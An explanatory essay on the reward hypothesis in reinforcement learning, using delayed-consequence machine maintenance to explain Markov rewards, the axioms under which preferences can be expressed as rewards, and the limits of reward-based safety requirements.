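# The reward hypothesis and the safety of policies learned where consequences are delayed

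## The question and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over the long run. The reward hypothesis is the claim that any goal can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. If so, the owner of a factory could assign a number to everything that matters there, leave a program to learn from those numbers, and get back a rule for running the machines.

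People would still have to decide whether to follow the rule. That decision is hardest when an action's result comes much later. In machine maintenance, for example, skipping a service saves money today but may cause a breakdown years later.

### One treatment and one failure

Suppose a machine part is due for a treatment that costs 25 now. If the crew skips it, the part fails 515 steps later, where a step is the interval between one decision and the next. Sensors can't detect the damage in between, and no later repair can undo it. Missing a coat of corrosion protection inside a sealed housing might have roughly this effect.

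The two numbers come from *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026), which compares ways of scheduling maintenance for six bearings that share one repair crew. In its model, a service costs 25, and the shortest-lived bearing ran for 515 recording windows of ten seconds, about 86 minutes, before it failed. That problem was easier than the one above, because the scheduling programs had access to each bearing's remaining life and a service restored a worn bearing. The hidden, irreversible damage is this report's own assumption, and it makes the delay as hard to handle as possible.

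*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), provides the usual vocabulary for such problems. The agent is whatever learns and decides, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a description of the situation, the state $S_t$, and picks an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and enters a new state. In the treatment example, the actions are "treat" and "omit". A cost is a negative reward, so treating brings −25 at once. Omitting brings 0 at once and −F 515 steps later, where F is the cost of the failure. Lee and colleagues tried values of F from 100 to 10,000.

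A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Formally, it assigns a probability to each action in every state. "Treat whenever treatment is due" is a policy, and so is "never treat".

The state needs more care than the other terms. Sutton and Barto require it to include everything about the past that affects the future, which is called the Markov property. Sensor readings alone fail that condition here, because they look the same whether or not the crew did its work. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, therefore separates the hidden state of the world from the agent's observation of it. Adding a service log would fix the problem, because once the state includes the omission and the number of steps since, the future again depends only on the state. The log would make the problem well posed, but a program reading it would still have no evidence that an omission matters until a part fails.

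The return is the quantity that the agent tries to make large. Sutton and Barto write it as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, and a reward $k$ steps after that one counts $\gamma^k$ as much. With γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward. With γ = 1 it weighs all rewards equally, which works for tasks that come to an end; for a task that goes on indefinitely the plain sum can be infinite. A reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ if γ is below 1, and to no finite number otherwise.

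If nothing else differs between the two choices, the return from treating is −25 and the return from omitting treatment is $-\gamma^{515}F$. Treating is better exactly when $\gamma^{515}F$ exceeds 25. Without discounting, $F$ only has to exceed 25, but with discounting it has to be larger, possibly very much larger.

Value is expected return: the average return from a given state, over all the chance events that may follow, if the agent keeps to a given policy. An action has a value too, namely the expected return from taking it now and following the policy afterwards. Values are useful because of a simple property of the return,

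$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

from which it follows that the value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that comes next. An agent with correct values for the best policy therefore never has to look more than one step ahead. It compares the value of "treat" with the value of "omit" today, and the failure 515 steps away is already inside the second number. Nearly all the difficulty lies in getting that number right.

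### The reward hypothesis

Sutton and Barto state the reward hypothesis right after they introduce the reward signal. They propose that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ..." an attempt to maximize the expected total of a scalar signal, called the reward, that the agent receives step by step.

In the hypothesis, "scalar" means a single number, so money, output and injury all go onto one scale. "Expected value" means an average over chance, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 counts exactly as much as a certain loss of 10. "Well thought of as" is the loosest phrase. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives it a precise reading, on which some reward and some discounting rule would rank every pair of policies in the same order as the goal does. On that reading, a suitable reward only has to exist, even if nobody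 has it in mind.

The sentence is older than the 2018 edition of the textbook. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) call it "Sutton and Littman's reward hypothesis" and give the dates 2004 for Richard Sutton and 2017 for Michael Littman, both reinforcement learning researchers. The lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) link the 2004 date to a web page and the 2017 date to a recorded lecture by Littman.

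Sutton and Barto's case for the hypothesis is practical. A designer can give a walking robot a reward in proportion to its forward motion, a robot in a maze −1 for every step before it escapes, and a chess program +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In their teaching slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, they ask students whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal, and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the hypothesis among three assumptions that the field should loosen. Skalse and Abate argue against it in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. Bowling and colleagues work out the conditions on a person's preferences under which it holds.

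Sutton's reward hypothesis is often discussed alongside a different claim with a similar name. *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) proposes that maximising reward suffices to produce most if not all of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. That claim concerns what pursuing reward produces, whereas Sutton's concerns which goals a reward can express, so either could be true and the other false. A factory owner who wants bearings serviced on time needs Sutton's claim to hold for that one goal, but does not need to settle how intelligence arises.

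### What exactly the program learns

"Learned maintenance policy" is a slightly treacherous phrase, because learning can produce the reward, the value estimate or the policy, and a given system may learn only some of these. Lee and colleagues wrote their reward by hand. The cost of a run of $T$ steps is

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,1 \cdot N_{\text{act}}(t) + 25 \cdot m(t) + c_{\text{f}} \cdot N_{\text{fail}}(t)\,\right]$$

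Here $N_{\text{act}}$ is the number of bearings in operation, $m$ is 1 on a step when the crew services a bearing and 0 otherwise, $N_{\text{fail}}$ is the number of bearings that fail on that step, and $c_{\text{f}}$ is the penalty for a failure, which corresponds to F in the treatment example. The reward on each step is the negative of the expression in brackets.

They trained two well-known algorithms on this reward. Deep Q-learning (DQN) trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, which is the return expected from it, and the policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. Its policy is a network that outputs action probabilities, and PPO raises the probability of actions it estimates did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. Both algorithms used the cost formula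 without changing it.

In other systems, the reward is also learned. Bowling and colleagues mention several ways a designer can convey a goal without writing a formula, including demonstrating the desired behaviour and ranking whole sequences of events. A program can then fit a reward function to what the designer supplies. Murphy's survey covers the same step for language models, where the reward function is fitted to human feedback.

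The distinction matters because experience can expose some of these errors more readily than others. If the program predicts no cost from omitting the treatment and the part fails at step 515, the failure shows that the value estimate was wrong, provided that somebody kept records for that long. Experience does not correct a wrong reward in this way. If the plant charges breakdowns to another department, so that F enters the formula as 0, the program will omit every treatment even if it predicts returns perfectly. Even with a sound reward and plenty of data, training may settle on a mediocre policy that no small adjustment improves.

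### What it takes for a policy to be safe to follow

A policy is safe if following it keeps the probability of serious failure below a stated limit in the conditions where people use it. The limit must cover a stated period, because a policy of never treating the part leads to no failures over any period shorter than 515 steps.

A policy can have the highest return and still be unsafe in this sense. Suppose the example is changed so that an omitted treatment leads to failure in only one case in ten, a failure costs 100, and there is no discounting. Omission now costs 10 on average and treatment costs 25, so the policy with the highest return omits the treatment, and one part in ten fails. If the plant's limit is one in a hundred, this policy is unsafe, even though the learning went perfectly. A failure cost above 250 would reverse the choice, but someone has to know to set it that high. Lee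 and colleagues built the same contrast into their comparison. Their planning program, which searches through possible schedules, treated any failure as infinitely costly and so ruled failures out wherever it could. Their learning programs used a finite penalty, so a schedule that risked failure could still score better if it needed fewer services.

Getting from what a plant's owner wants to a policy that people can rely on depends on four conditions: the goal can be expressed as a reward, the reward in use is the right one, the learner finds a good policy for that reward, and somebody can check the result.

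The reward hypothesis holds for a particular goal if some sum of step-by-step numbers ranks policies correctly by that goal. Such a sum is easy to find for "keep costs down", but it is not obvious that one exists for "keep costs down, but never let the chance of failure pass one in a hundred".

Even where a right reward exists, the one in use may be different. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them and lose the game. The bearing formula has a similar but less obvious fault. It assigns a cost of 1 per step to a working bearing and none to a failed one, and it leaves out lost production. Each run lasts 8,000 steps and the learning programs cannot service a bearing once it has failed, so a bearing that fails at step 515 saves 7,485 in operating costs over the rest of the run. That is more than the failure penalty in four of the five settings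 that Lee and colleagues tried. This may not matter much for comparing algorithms under the same formula, but it is the wrong reward for a plant that needs its bearings to turn, and a more capable learner would only get better at letting them fail.

The learner has to connect a failure with an omission 515 steps earlier. The review *Potential, Challenges and Future Directions for Deep Learning in Prognostics and Health* (2020) describes a common way to set up the problem. The state is the age and condition of a component. Maintenance earns a moderate reward, and skipping it earns a high reward if the component survives the step and a low one if it fails. In the hidden-damage case, the learner gets the high reward as soon as it skips maintenance and the low reward only when the component fails. The return includes both rewards, but a learner whose experience stops at step 400 has seen only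 the high one.

The same delay makes a policy hard to check. In a trial of 500 steps, a policy that treats the part looks the same as one that never does. Old records may not help either, because if the previous crew always treated the part, the records contain no cases where it was left untreated.

If any one of the four links breaks, the policy is unsafe to follow, because each link can pass on only what it received from the one before. The people using the policy then face a probability of failure that is either above their limit or unknown to them.

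## When a preference can be written as a reward

A program trained by reward can serve a plant owner's goal only if some reward expresses that goal. In economics, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person's choices look as if the person were maximising the average of some number exactly when the person's preferences satisfy four conditions, known as axioms. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, about time, and prove that a goal can be expressed as a step-by-step reward if and only if it satisfies all five.

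### Goals as rankings of histories

Bowling and colleagues call an agent's sequence of observations and actions a history. For a maintenance program, a short history might be "normal vibration, omit; normal vibration, omit; high vibration, service". They define a goal as a ranking of histories. Machines don't behave the same way every time, so the ranking also has to cover gambles, such as a 90% chance of a quiet year and a 10% chance of a breakdown. The ranking doesn't refer to any particular machine. An owner can prefer a year with no breakdowns to a year with two, whether or not the plant can achieve either.

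The ranking of histories determines a ranking of policies. In a given plant, each policy produces a distribution over histories of length $n$, for every $n$. Bowling and colleagues count policy 1 as at least as good as policy 2 if, for every $n$ beyond some length $N$, the owner likes the first policy's distribution at least as much as the second's.

This definition suits delayed consequences. Suppose the part fails 515 steps after a missed treatment, with no discounting and a failure penalty above 25. Omitting the treatment gives a total reward 25 higher over any history that stops before the failure, and a lower total over any history that includes it. Only the long run counts under this definition, so treating ranks higher. Some pairs of policies remain unranked, because two policies could keep overtaking each other forever.

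Bowling and colleagues give each transition $t$ its own reward $r(t)$ and its own discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, where a transition is an observation and the action that follows it. Setting every discount to 1 also covers comparisons of average reward. A discount of 0 excludes all later rewards, which would suit the day the plant scraps the machine.

Not every ranking of histories has an $r$ and a $\gamma$ that match it. The axioms pick out the rankings that do.

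### The four classical axioms

$A \succsim B$ means that the owner likes gamble $A$ at least as much as gamble $B$, and $A \sim B$ means that the owner is indifferent between them.

Completeness requires that for any two gambles $A$ and $B$, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$. Suppose one maintenance plan risks a week's lost production and another risks a minor injury to a fitter. Under completeness, the owner may prefer either plan or be indifferent between them, but may not hold that they can't be compared. Some philosophers think certain values can't be compared.

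Transitivity requires that if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. An owner who prefers monthly servicing to quarterly and quarterly to annual has to prefer monthly to annual.

Independence says that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles doesn't change which is better. For any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A \succsim B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$$

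Say the owner prefers service contract A to service contract B, and there is a 30% chance that head office will replace the machine before either contract starts. The owner should still sign contract A, because the choice matters only if the machine isn't replaced, and in that case the owner prefers A.

Continuity requires that if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is some probability $p$ at which $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$. Let A be a year with no service and no breakdown, B a year with one service and no breakdown, and C a year with a breakdown. An owner who counts the service as a loss of 25 and a breakdown as a loss of 1,000 is indifferent when skipping the service carries a 2.5% chance of breakdown. Continuity rules out an owner who would refuse any chance of breakdown, however small, to save the price of a service. A fixed limit on expected harm can violate both continuity and independence.

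Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that someone with those preferences always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The only changes to $u$ that preserve the preferences are multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to all of them.

### Why a utility is not yet a reward

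The theorem attaches a number to each whole history. A reinforcement learner needs a number after each step. Bowling and colleagues point out that it is always possible to get one from the other by taking differences. If transition $t$ follows history $h$, let the reward be

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history with $t$ added at the end. These rewards add up to the right total, so in a sense the four axioms already vindicate the reward hypothesis. But this reward depends on everything that has happened before.

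Suppose an owner regards the first breakdown in a year as costing 1,000 and the second as costing 3,000, because by then customers are leaving. Each service costs 25 whenever it happens. These preferences satisfy all four axioms, with a utility of −1,000 for a year with one breakdown and −4,000 for a year with two, less 25 for each service. The reward for a breakdown is therefore −1,000 if it is the first that year and −3,000 if it is the second, but the latest sensor reading doesn't show which it is.

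The right action also depends on what has already happened. Suppose eight extra services, costing 200 in total, would prevent a 10% chance of breakdown. Early in the year, the expected cost of skipping them is 100, so the owner skips them. After one breakdown, the expected cost of skipping them is 300, so the owner pays for them.

A program could in principle remember everything, but the size of the memory is a serious obstacle. If the crew chooses between "service" and "omit" at each of 515 steps, there are $2^{515}$, or about $10^{155}$, possible sequences of choices. The four axioms alone allow each sequence to have its own unrelated utility, in which case the program could learn nothing about one sequence from experience of another. Bowling and colleagues add that a program with limited memory, or a human supervisor, may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the whole sequence.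 They therefore look for the extra condition under which a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step, is enough.

### Temporal γ-indifference

The fifth axiom says that putting the same step in front of two futures shrinks the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. In terms of utilities, for any futures $A$ and $B$,

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A) - u(B)\bigr]$$

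An axiom about preferences can't mention utilities, so Bowling and colleagues rearrange the equation into a statement about two gambles. Moving the negative terms across and dividing by $1+\gamma(t)$ turns the coefficients into probabilities. With $q$ as shorthand for $1/(1+\gamma(t))$, the result is

$$q\,(t \cdot A) + (1-q)\,B \;\sim\; q\,(t \cdot B) + (1-q)\,A$$

This axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is easiest to understand when $\gamma(t) = 1$ and both probabilities are one half. Let $t$ be a day's shutdown for inspection, $A$ a quiet year and $B$ a year with a breakdown. In the first gamble, a coin toss gives either a shutdown followed by the quiet year or the breakdown year with no shutdown. In the second, it gives either a shutdown followed by the breakdown year or the quiet year with no shutdown. In both gambles, each kind of year has probability one half, and so does the shutdown.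 The gambles differ only in which year the shutdown delays, and the axiom requires the owner to be indifferent between them.

With this axiom added, the theorem of Bowling and colleagues says that there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$, both depending only on the latest transition, for which

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history after $t$, and the expected value of $u$ ranks all gambles as the owner does. Conversely, any goal that has such a reward satisfies the five axioms.

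The proof is short. The first four axioms supply a utility, and one may add a constant so that the empty history has utility 0. Let $r(t)$ be the utility of the history that consists of $t$ alone. Now apply the fifth axiom with $A = h$ and $B$ the empty history, take the utility of each side, and multiply through by $1+\gamma(t)$. What remains is $u(t \cdot h) + \gamma(t)\cdot 0 = r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$, as required. Using the formula repeatedly on three steps gives

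$$u(t_1 t_2 t_3) = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3)$$

and if γ is the same at every step this is the ordinary discounted return.

The preferences of the owner with escalating breakdown costs violate the fifth axiom. The difference between a quiet future and one with a breakdown is 1,000 without an earlier breakdown and 3,000 after one, so the factor $\gamma(t)$ would have to be 3. But the difference between a future with one service and a future with none is 25 in both cases, so $\gamma(t)$ would also have to be 1, which is impossible. Adding the number of breakdowns so far this year to the observation solves the problem, because the first and second breakdowns are then different transitions and can have different rewards.

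Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for building the reward from the preferences. It sorts the possible transitions, each taken once and then twice in a row, from worst to best. For each one, it then finds the gamble between the best and the worst that is equally preferred. An owner would have to answer a long series of questions like "what chance of a breakdown would you accept to avoid this service?" The number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of transitions, which is reasonable for a simple machine, but the owner might not answer consistently.

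Psychologists have shown repeatedly that people's choices break the classical axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it, so inconsistent behaviour doesn't prove that the goal is inconsistent. That seems right, but if the designer of a maintenance program takes the goal from an owner's choices, the inconsistencies in those choices carry over into the goal.

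### Two earlier results

Two earlier papers arrived at nearly the same formula. One of them, *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), starts from seven axioms, four of which are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Another, dynamic consistency, requires an agent to rank two plans the same way before and after it acts. A manager who schedules a service for day 100 but always prefers to postpone it when that day arrives may be violating a requirement of this kind.

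In Pitis's result, as in that of Bowling and colleagues, the value of acting is an immediate reward plus a multiple of the value of what follows. The multiple can depend on the state and the action, and it can exceed 1 at some steps as long as the weight on rewards in the distant future eventually shrinks toward zero.

Pitis uses an example to show that a fixed discount isn't general enough. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and it can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. The example also assigns values to various routes down. A reward with a discount of 0.9 that gets the best policy right then gives the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, so it wrongly ranks the middle path above the high path. Pitis proves that every fixed discount below 1 fails in this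 example.

A fixed discount can still identify the best policy. Pitis proves that for any discount below 1, exactly one reward gives the correct value both to the best policy and to every policy that deviates from it only once. The errors appear among policies that deviate repeatedly. This considerably limits the result's usefulness for maintenance, because training often ends with an imperfect policy, and the owner then needs to know which of two imperfect policies is better. Pitis also recalls that Richard Bellman's 1957 study of these decision problems arose from a question about replacing equipment, so the framework was a model of one kind of task before people claimed it could express any goal.

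The other forerunner is Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. They add one axiom to the classical four, memorylessness: if two futures start from the same state, the path by which the agent reached that state makes no difference to which future is better. From this they derive

$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau)$$

where τ is whatever follows transition $t$, and the multiplier $m(t)$ can be any positive number. Preferences that once needed a separate number for each history now need two numbers for each transition. To get the plain undiscounted sum, in which $m(t)$ is always 1, they need a stronger axiom, additivity. Bowling and colleagues show that temporal γ-indifference covers both cases, depending on which values of γ one allows.

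The owner whose second breakdown costs more violates memorylessness by skipping the eight services before a breakdown and buying them after one. In all three papers, the difficulty is that a Markov reward can express a preference about the future only if the current state contains everything about the past that the preference depends on. An environment can have the Markov property without meeting this condition. For example, a machine may run identically after one breakdown or two, even though the owner cares how many there have been.

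### The agent's goals and the designer's

So far, the histories in the theorem consist of what the agent itself observes. Bowling and colleagues call goals that rank these histories subjective. In a factory, the goal belongs to the designer, who usually sees things the agent doesn't, such as warranty claims, accident reports or a customer's complaint. Bowling and colleagues call goals that rank the designer's own histories objective.

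The theorem also holds when the designer's observations replace the agent's. If the designer's preferences satisfy the five axioms, there is a reward that depends only on the designer's latest observation. The designer multiplies this reward by the discounts and passes the result to the agent, which adds up what it receives.

This is useful for maintenance, because the designer can keep the breakdown count or the service log and use it to set the rewards. But the theorem guarantees only that a correct reward exists, not that the agent can predict it from what it observes. If the agent can't see the log, it can't tell why a second breakdown brings a penalty three times as large as the first, and it can't learn to be more careful after the first one.

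### Three kinds of task

Two years before Bowling and colleagues, Abel and colleagues started from a different setup, in which a designer, Alice, wants a learning agent, Bob, to do something and can communicate with him only through a reward. The environment is finite, and Alice knows it completely. Policies are deterministic, so each assigns one action to each state. The discount is part of the environment, and Alice chooses a Markov reward.

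"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" covers three kinds of task that Alice might have in mind. She might divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, for instance by accepting any schedule that services every pump before winter. She might partially order policies, ranking prompt servicing above late servicing and late servicing above none, but leaving other pairs unranked. Or she might partially order trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, for instance by ranking an overhaul finished within thirty days above one that takes longer.

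A reward expresses the task if the expected returns from the starting state fall in the order that Alice wants. For a set of acceptable policies, the strict version of this requirement is that they all tie for the highest return, while the looser version only requires each of them to have a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

Their main theorem is that, in some environments, each of the three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. "Always north" and "always east" are both acceptable, but a mixture of the two is not. A reward that depends only on the current square and move can't reflect whether the move matches the previous ones.

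### Two engines and two mechanics

The same difficulty arises in a maintenance rule. Suppose two mechanics, a and b, are available to service an aircraft's two engines. The rule requires a different mechanic for each engine, because a mechanic who fits a seal wrongly on one may well make the same mistake on the other, and the aircraft could then lose both. If "ab" means the policy in which a services the first engine and b the second, the rule permits ab and ba and forbids aa and bb.

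Let $r_1(x)$ be the reward when mechanic $x$ services the first engine and $r_2(y)$ the reward when mechanic $y$ services the second. If the state records only which engine is next, the returns are

$$V(xy) = r_1(x) + \gamma\, r_2(y)$$

Adding the two permitted policies gives $r_1(a) + r_1(b) + \gamma[r_2(a) + r_2(b)]$. Adding the two forbidden ones gives the same four terms, so

$$V(ab) + V(ba) = V(aa) + V(bb)$$

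If both permitted policies beat both forbidden ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No choice of rewards can make it larger, even under the looser of the two requirements.

A designer might settle for rewards that make ab alone score highest. The program would then obey the rule whenever ab was available. But the equation implies that if $V(ab)$ is higher than both $V(aa)$ and $V(bb)$, then $V(ba)$ must be lower than both. With a reward of 1 for a on the first engine, 1 for b on the second and 0 otherwise, and no discounting, ab scores 2, aa and bb score 1 each, and ba scores 0. If mechanic a can't start until the second engine, the program can choose only between ba and bb, and it will choose bb, which the rule forbids.

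Recording in the state who serviced the first engine removes the problem. The second state is now either "second engine, first serviced by a" or "second engine, first serviced by b". Let the reward be −1 if the same mechanic services both engines and 0 otherwise. Then ab and ba both score 0, and aa and bb both score $-\gamma$.

Real aviation rules are more complicated. *Subpart L—Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* of the US airline rules (eCFR, current to 18 August 2026) restricts "dual maintenance" on two-engine aircraft used for extended operations, meaning flights far from any airport where the aircraft could land. By default, the airline may not work on the same or a substantially similar critical system twice in one maintenance visit if a mistake could make such a system fail. If this is unavoidable, either different technicians must do the two jobs, or one technician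 must do both under the direct supervision of a second qualified person. In either case, a qualified person must then run a verification test on the ground and any in-flight test that the airline's programme requires.

The two-mechanics rule is therefore a simplification. Under the real rule, different people should preferably do the two jobs on the same visit, but a single technician may do both with supervision. Among unsupervised allocations, the structure and the equation are the same. Another provision in the same set of rules, which bars anyone from carrying out a required inspection of their own work, matches the example more closely. If a and b are both qualified to do the work and to inspect it, the permitted pairs are again ab and ba. In practice an airline would check its records before assigning the inspector, which amounts to adding the missing information to the state.

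### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give a method that takes an environment and a task and either returns a suitable reward or reports that there is none. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy visits a state and takes a given action there. One can calculate these weights without knowing the rewards, so "policy 1 is better than policy 2" becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The method uses linear programming to find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no reward expresses the task. For the two mechanics, the inequalities contradict each other and the method reports failure.

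The running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For an ordering of policies, however, that size includes Alice's list of comparisons. A machine with 20 states and 3 possible actions in each has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, so a full ordering would be far too long to write down. The method also requires that any number be allowed as a reward. If Alice may use only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such problems efficiently.

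Abel and colleagues used the method to estimate how often a task has no Markov reward. For each data point, they randomly generated 200 sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states, three actions and a discount of 0.95. They varied six features, including the number of states, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed from one another. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward. More tasks had one under the looser requirement than under the strict one, and fewer had one as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. They warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

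This experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are not confined to contrived examples, but it is weak evidence of how common they are among tasks that people want done. Part of the proof behind the method shows why. Under the strict requirement, any acceptable policy must be reachable from any other by changing the action in one state at a time, with every policy along the way also acceptable. The two-mechanics rule fails because getting from ab to ba, the two policies it permits, means going through aa or bb, which it forbids. A task with just two acceptable policies can therefore pass only if they differ in a single state. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, and each differs in a single state from only 8 of the other 80, so at most one random pair in ten can pass. Real maintenance goals rarely consist of two policies chosen at random, and an owner who accepts a policy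 will usually accept many small variations on it.

A second experiment checked that a program can learn from a reward designed in this way. The environment was a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, in which the agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent moved at right angles to the direct route and waited for a slip to carry it forward. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly found an acceptable policy under the designed reward. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended up slightly further from the acceptable policies on average. This was an easy test of learning because the designed reward already encoded the right policies, which Alice had to know before she could construct it.

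### One reward for several plants

A company with several plants might want to use the same reward function at all of them. The linear programming method extends easily to this case by pooling the inequalities from all the environments. But Abel and colleagues prove that the pooled problem can have no solution even when each environment has a suitable reward function of its own.

Their proof uses two environments with the same three states. In both, the agent begins in a start state and moves to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, whatever it does. After that, in the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent in its current state and action 2 switches it between states 1 and 2. In the second, the effects are reversed. The task in both is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first environment, doing this leads the agent to state 1 and keeps it there, so state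 1 must have the higher reward. In the second, it leads the agent to state 2 and keeps it there, so state 2 must have the higher reward, and no single reward function can express the task in both environments.

The proof allows the reward to depend only on the state. If it could also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for each correct action and 0 for each wrong one would work in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar failures exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they don't prove it.

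In the framework of Bowling and colleagues, preferences rank histories without reference to any environment, so a goal that satisfies the five axioms has one reward that is right in every plant. This requires the owner's goal to be about what happens. "Open valve 1 when the tank is full" is a good instruction in one plant but could be disastrous in another with different pipework, whereas "don't let the tank overflow" is the same goal in both.

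### What goes wrong in the two counterexamples

Abel and colleagues illustrate their theorem with two small examples, and Bowling and colleagues trace each to a different cause.

In one example, the only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the left-hand state and action 1 in the right-hand state. Because action 2 keeps the agent on the left, it never reaches the right-hand state. A policy that differs only in the right-hand state therefore produces the same history, so no reward can separate the two. This preference violates Bowling and colleagues' assumption that preferences between policies depend only on the histories they produce. One of Pitis's axioms also excludes such preferences.

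People who run dangerous equipment care what a controller would do in an emergency that hasn't happened yet. If the emergency has any chance of occurring, two policies that respond to it differently produce different distributions over histories, and a reward can distinguish them. If it can't occur, the owner's preference is about the controller's design, not about anything that will happen in the plant. In practice the emergency usually has a small probability that nobody knows exactly, so a suitable reward exists, but a learning controller may almost never encounter the emergency in which that reward would distinguish the policies.

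The other example has the same structure as the two mechanics, and the fifth axiom fails in both. After a has serviced the first engine, the owner prefers b for the second. Since $\gamma(t)$ can't be negative, the axiom then implies that b servicing the second engine is better, considered on its own, than a servicing it. After b has serviced the first engine, the owner prefers a for the second, which implies the opposite. The contradiction requires both preferences, since either alone is consistent with the axiom. Letting the discount vary from step to step doesn't help, because any positive factor preserves the order of the two futures. If the state includes the first mechanic's name, "b after a" and "b after b" are different transitions and the contradiction disappears.

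Bowling and colleagues also object to the earlier paper's starting point. They argue that an agent whose goal is a list of acceptable policies has little left to work out, whereas an agent whose goal is described by outcomes must still find behaviour that brings them about. This is a fair point about intelligence, but safety rules often do concern conduct. Regulators forbid a mechanic to inspect his own work, even though the work is often fine. The two accounts can be partly reconciled because histories include actions, so a rule about conduct is also a preference about histories, provided that the history records who did what.

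### Reward as a language

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) put these results into a wider setting, using the distinction from linguistics between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. In their view, rewards are the syntax of a goal and add up to values much as words combine into sentences. The goal's meaning is the resulting preference over policies.

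A reward of 7 therefore means nothing on its own. Doubling every cost in a maintenance formula doesn't change the goal, but some changes that look harmless do. Suppose a designer tries to speed up learning by adding a bonus each time a repair improves a machine's condition. Without a matching penalty when the condition gets worse, the program can earn more by repeatedly letting the machine decay and repairing it. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues on which bonuses are safe. Each bonus must equal the change in some fixed score of the state, adjusted for discounting, so that leaving a state and returning to it earns no net bonus.

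Markov reward is one of several languages for stating goals, which differ in what they can express and how easy they are to use. Abel and Ho compare eleven of them. Markov reward is among the less expressive on their list, but it works with dynamic programming, the family of efficient methods that calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Temporal logic lets a designer write conditions such as "never a before b", and it can express preferences about order and timing that Markov reward can't. A rule like the one about the two mechanics would be easy to state in temporal logic.

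Their summary overstates the 2021 theorem by claiming that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. Abel and colleagues proved only that such environments exist. The stronger claim is false for an environment with a single decision between two actions, because a designer can reward either action more or reward both equally, and these are the only possible tasks.

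The comparison with language also helps explain why adding information to the state works so well. It enlarges the vocabulary of reward without changing the grammar. A designer who can record the number of breakdowns, or the name of the first mechanic, can give different rewards to situations that previously looked identical. The drawback is a larger state space. Recording which of ten mechanics last serviced each of six machines multiplies the number of states by a million, and the program has to learn what to do in all of them.

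## Safety requirements that one reward may not express

A designer can express many goals as a reward by recording more in the state, such as the number of breakdowns so far or the name of the last mechanic. That doesn't work for a limit on the probability of failure, which is one of the most common safety requirements. Other requirements, such as absolute priority for safety or always keeping a way to shut down, cause different problems, some much easier to fix than others.

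### A limit on the probability of failure

Suppose a plant operator has two policies for a machine. Policy A skips all servicing, costs nothing and leads to a failure in 3% of runs. Policy B costs 100 per run and never leads to a failure. The operator wants to spend as little as possible while keeping the probability of failure to at most 1%.

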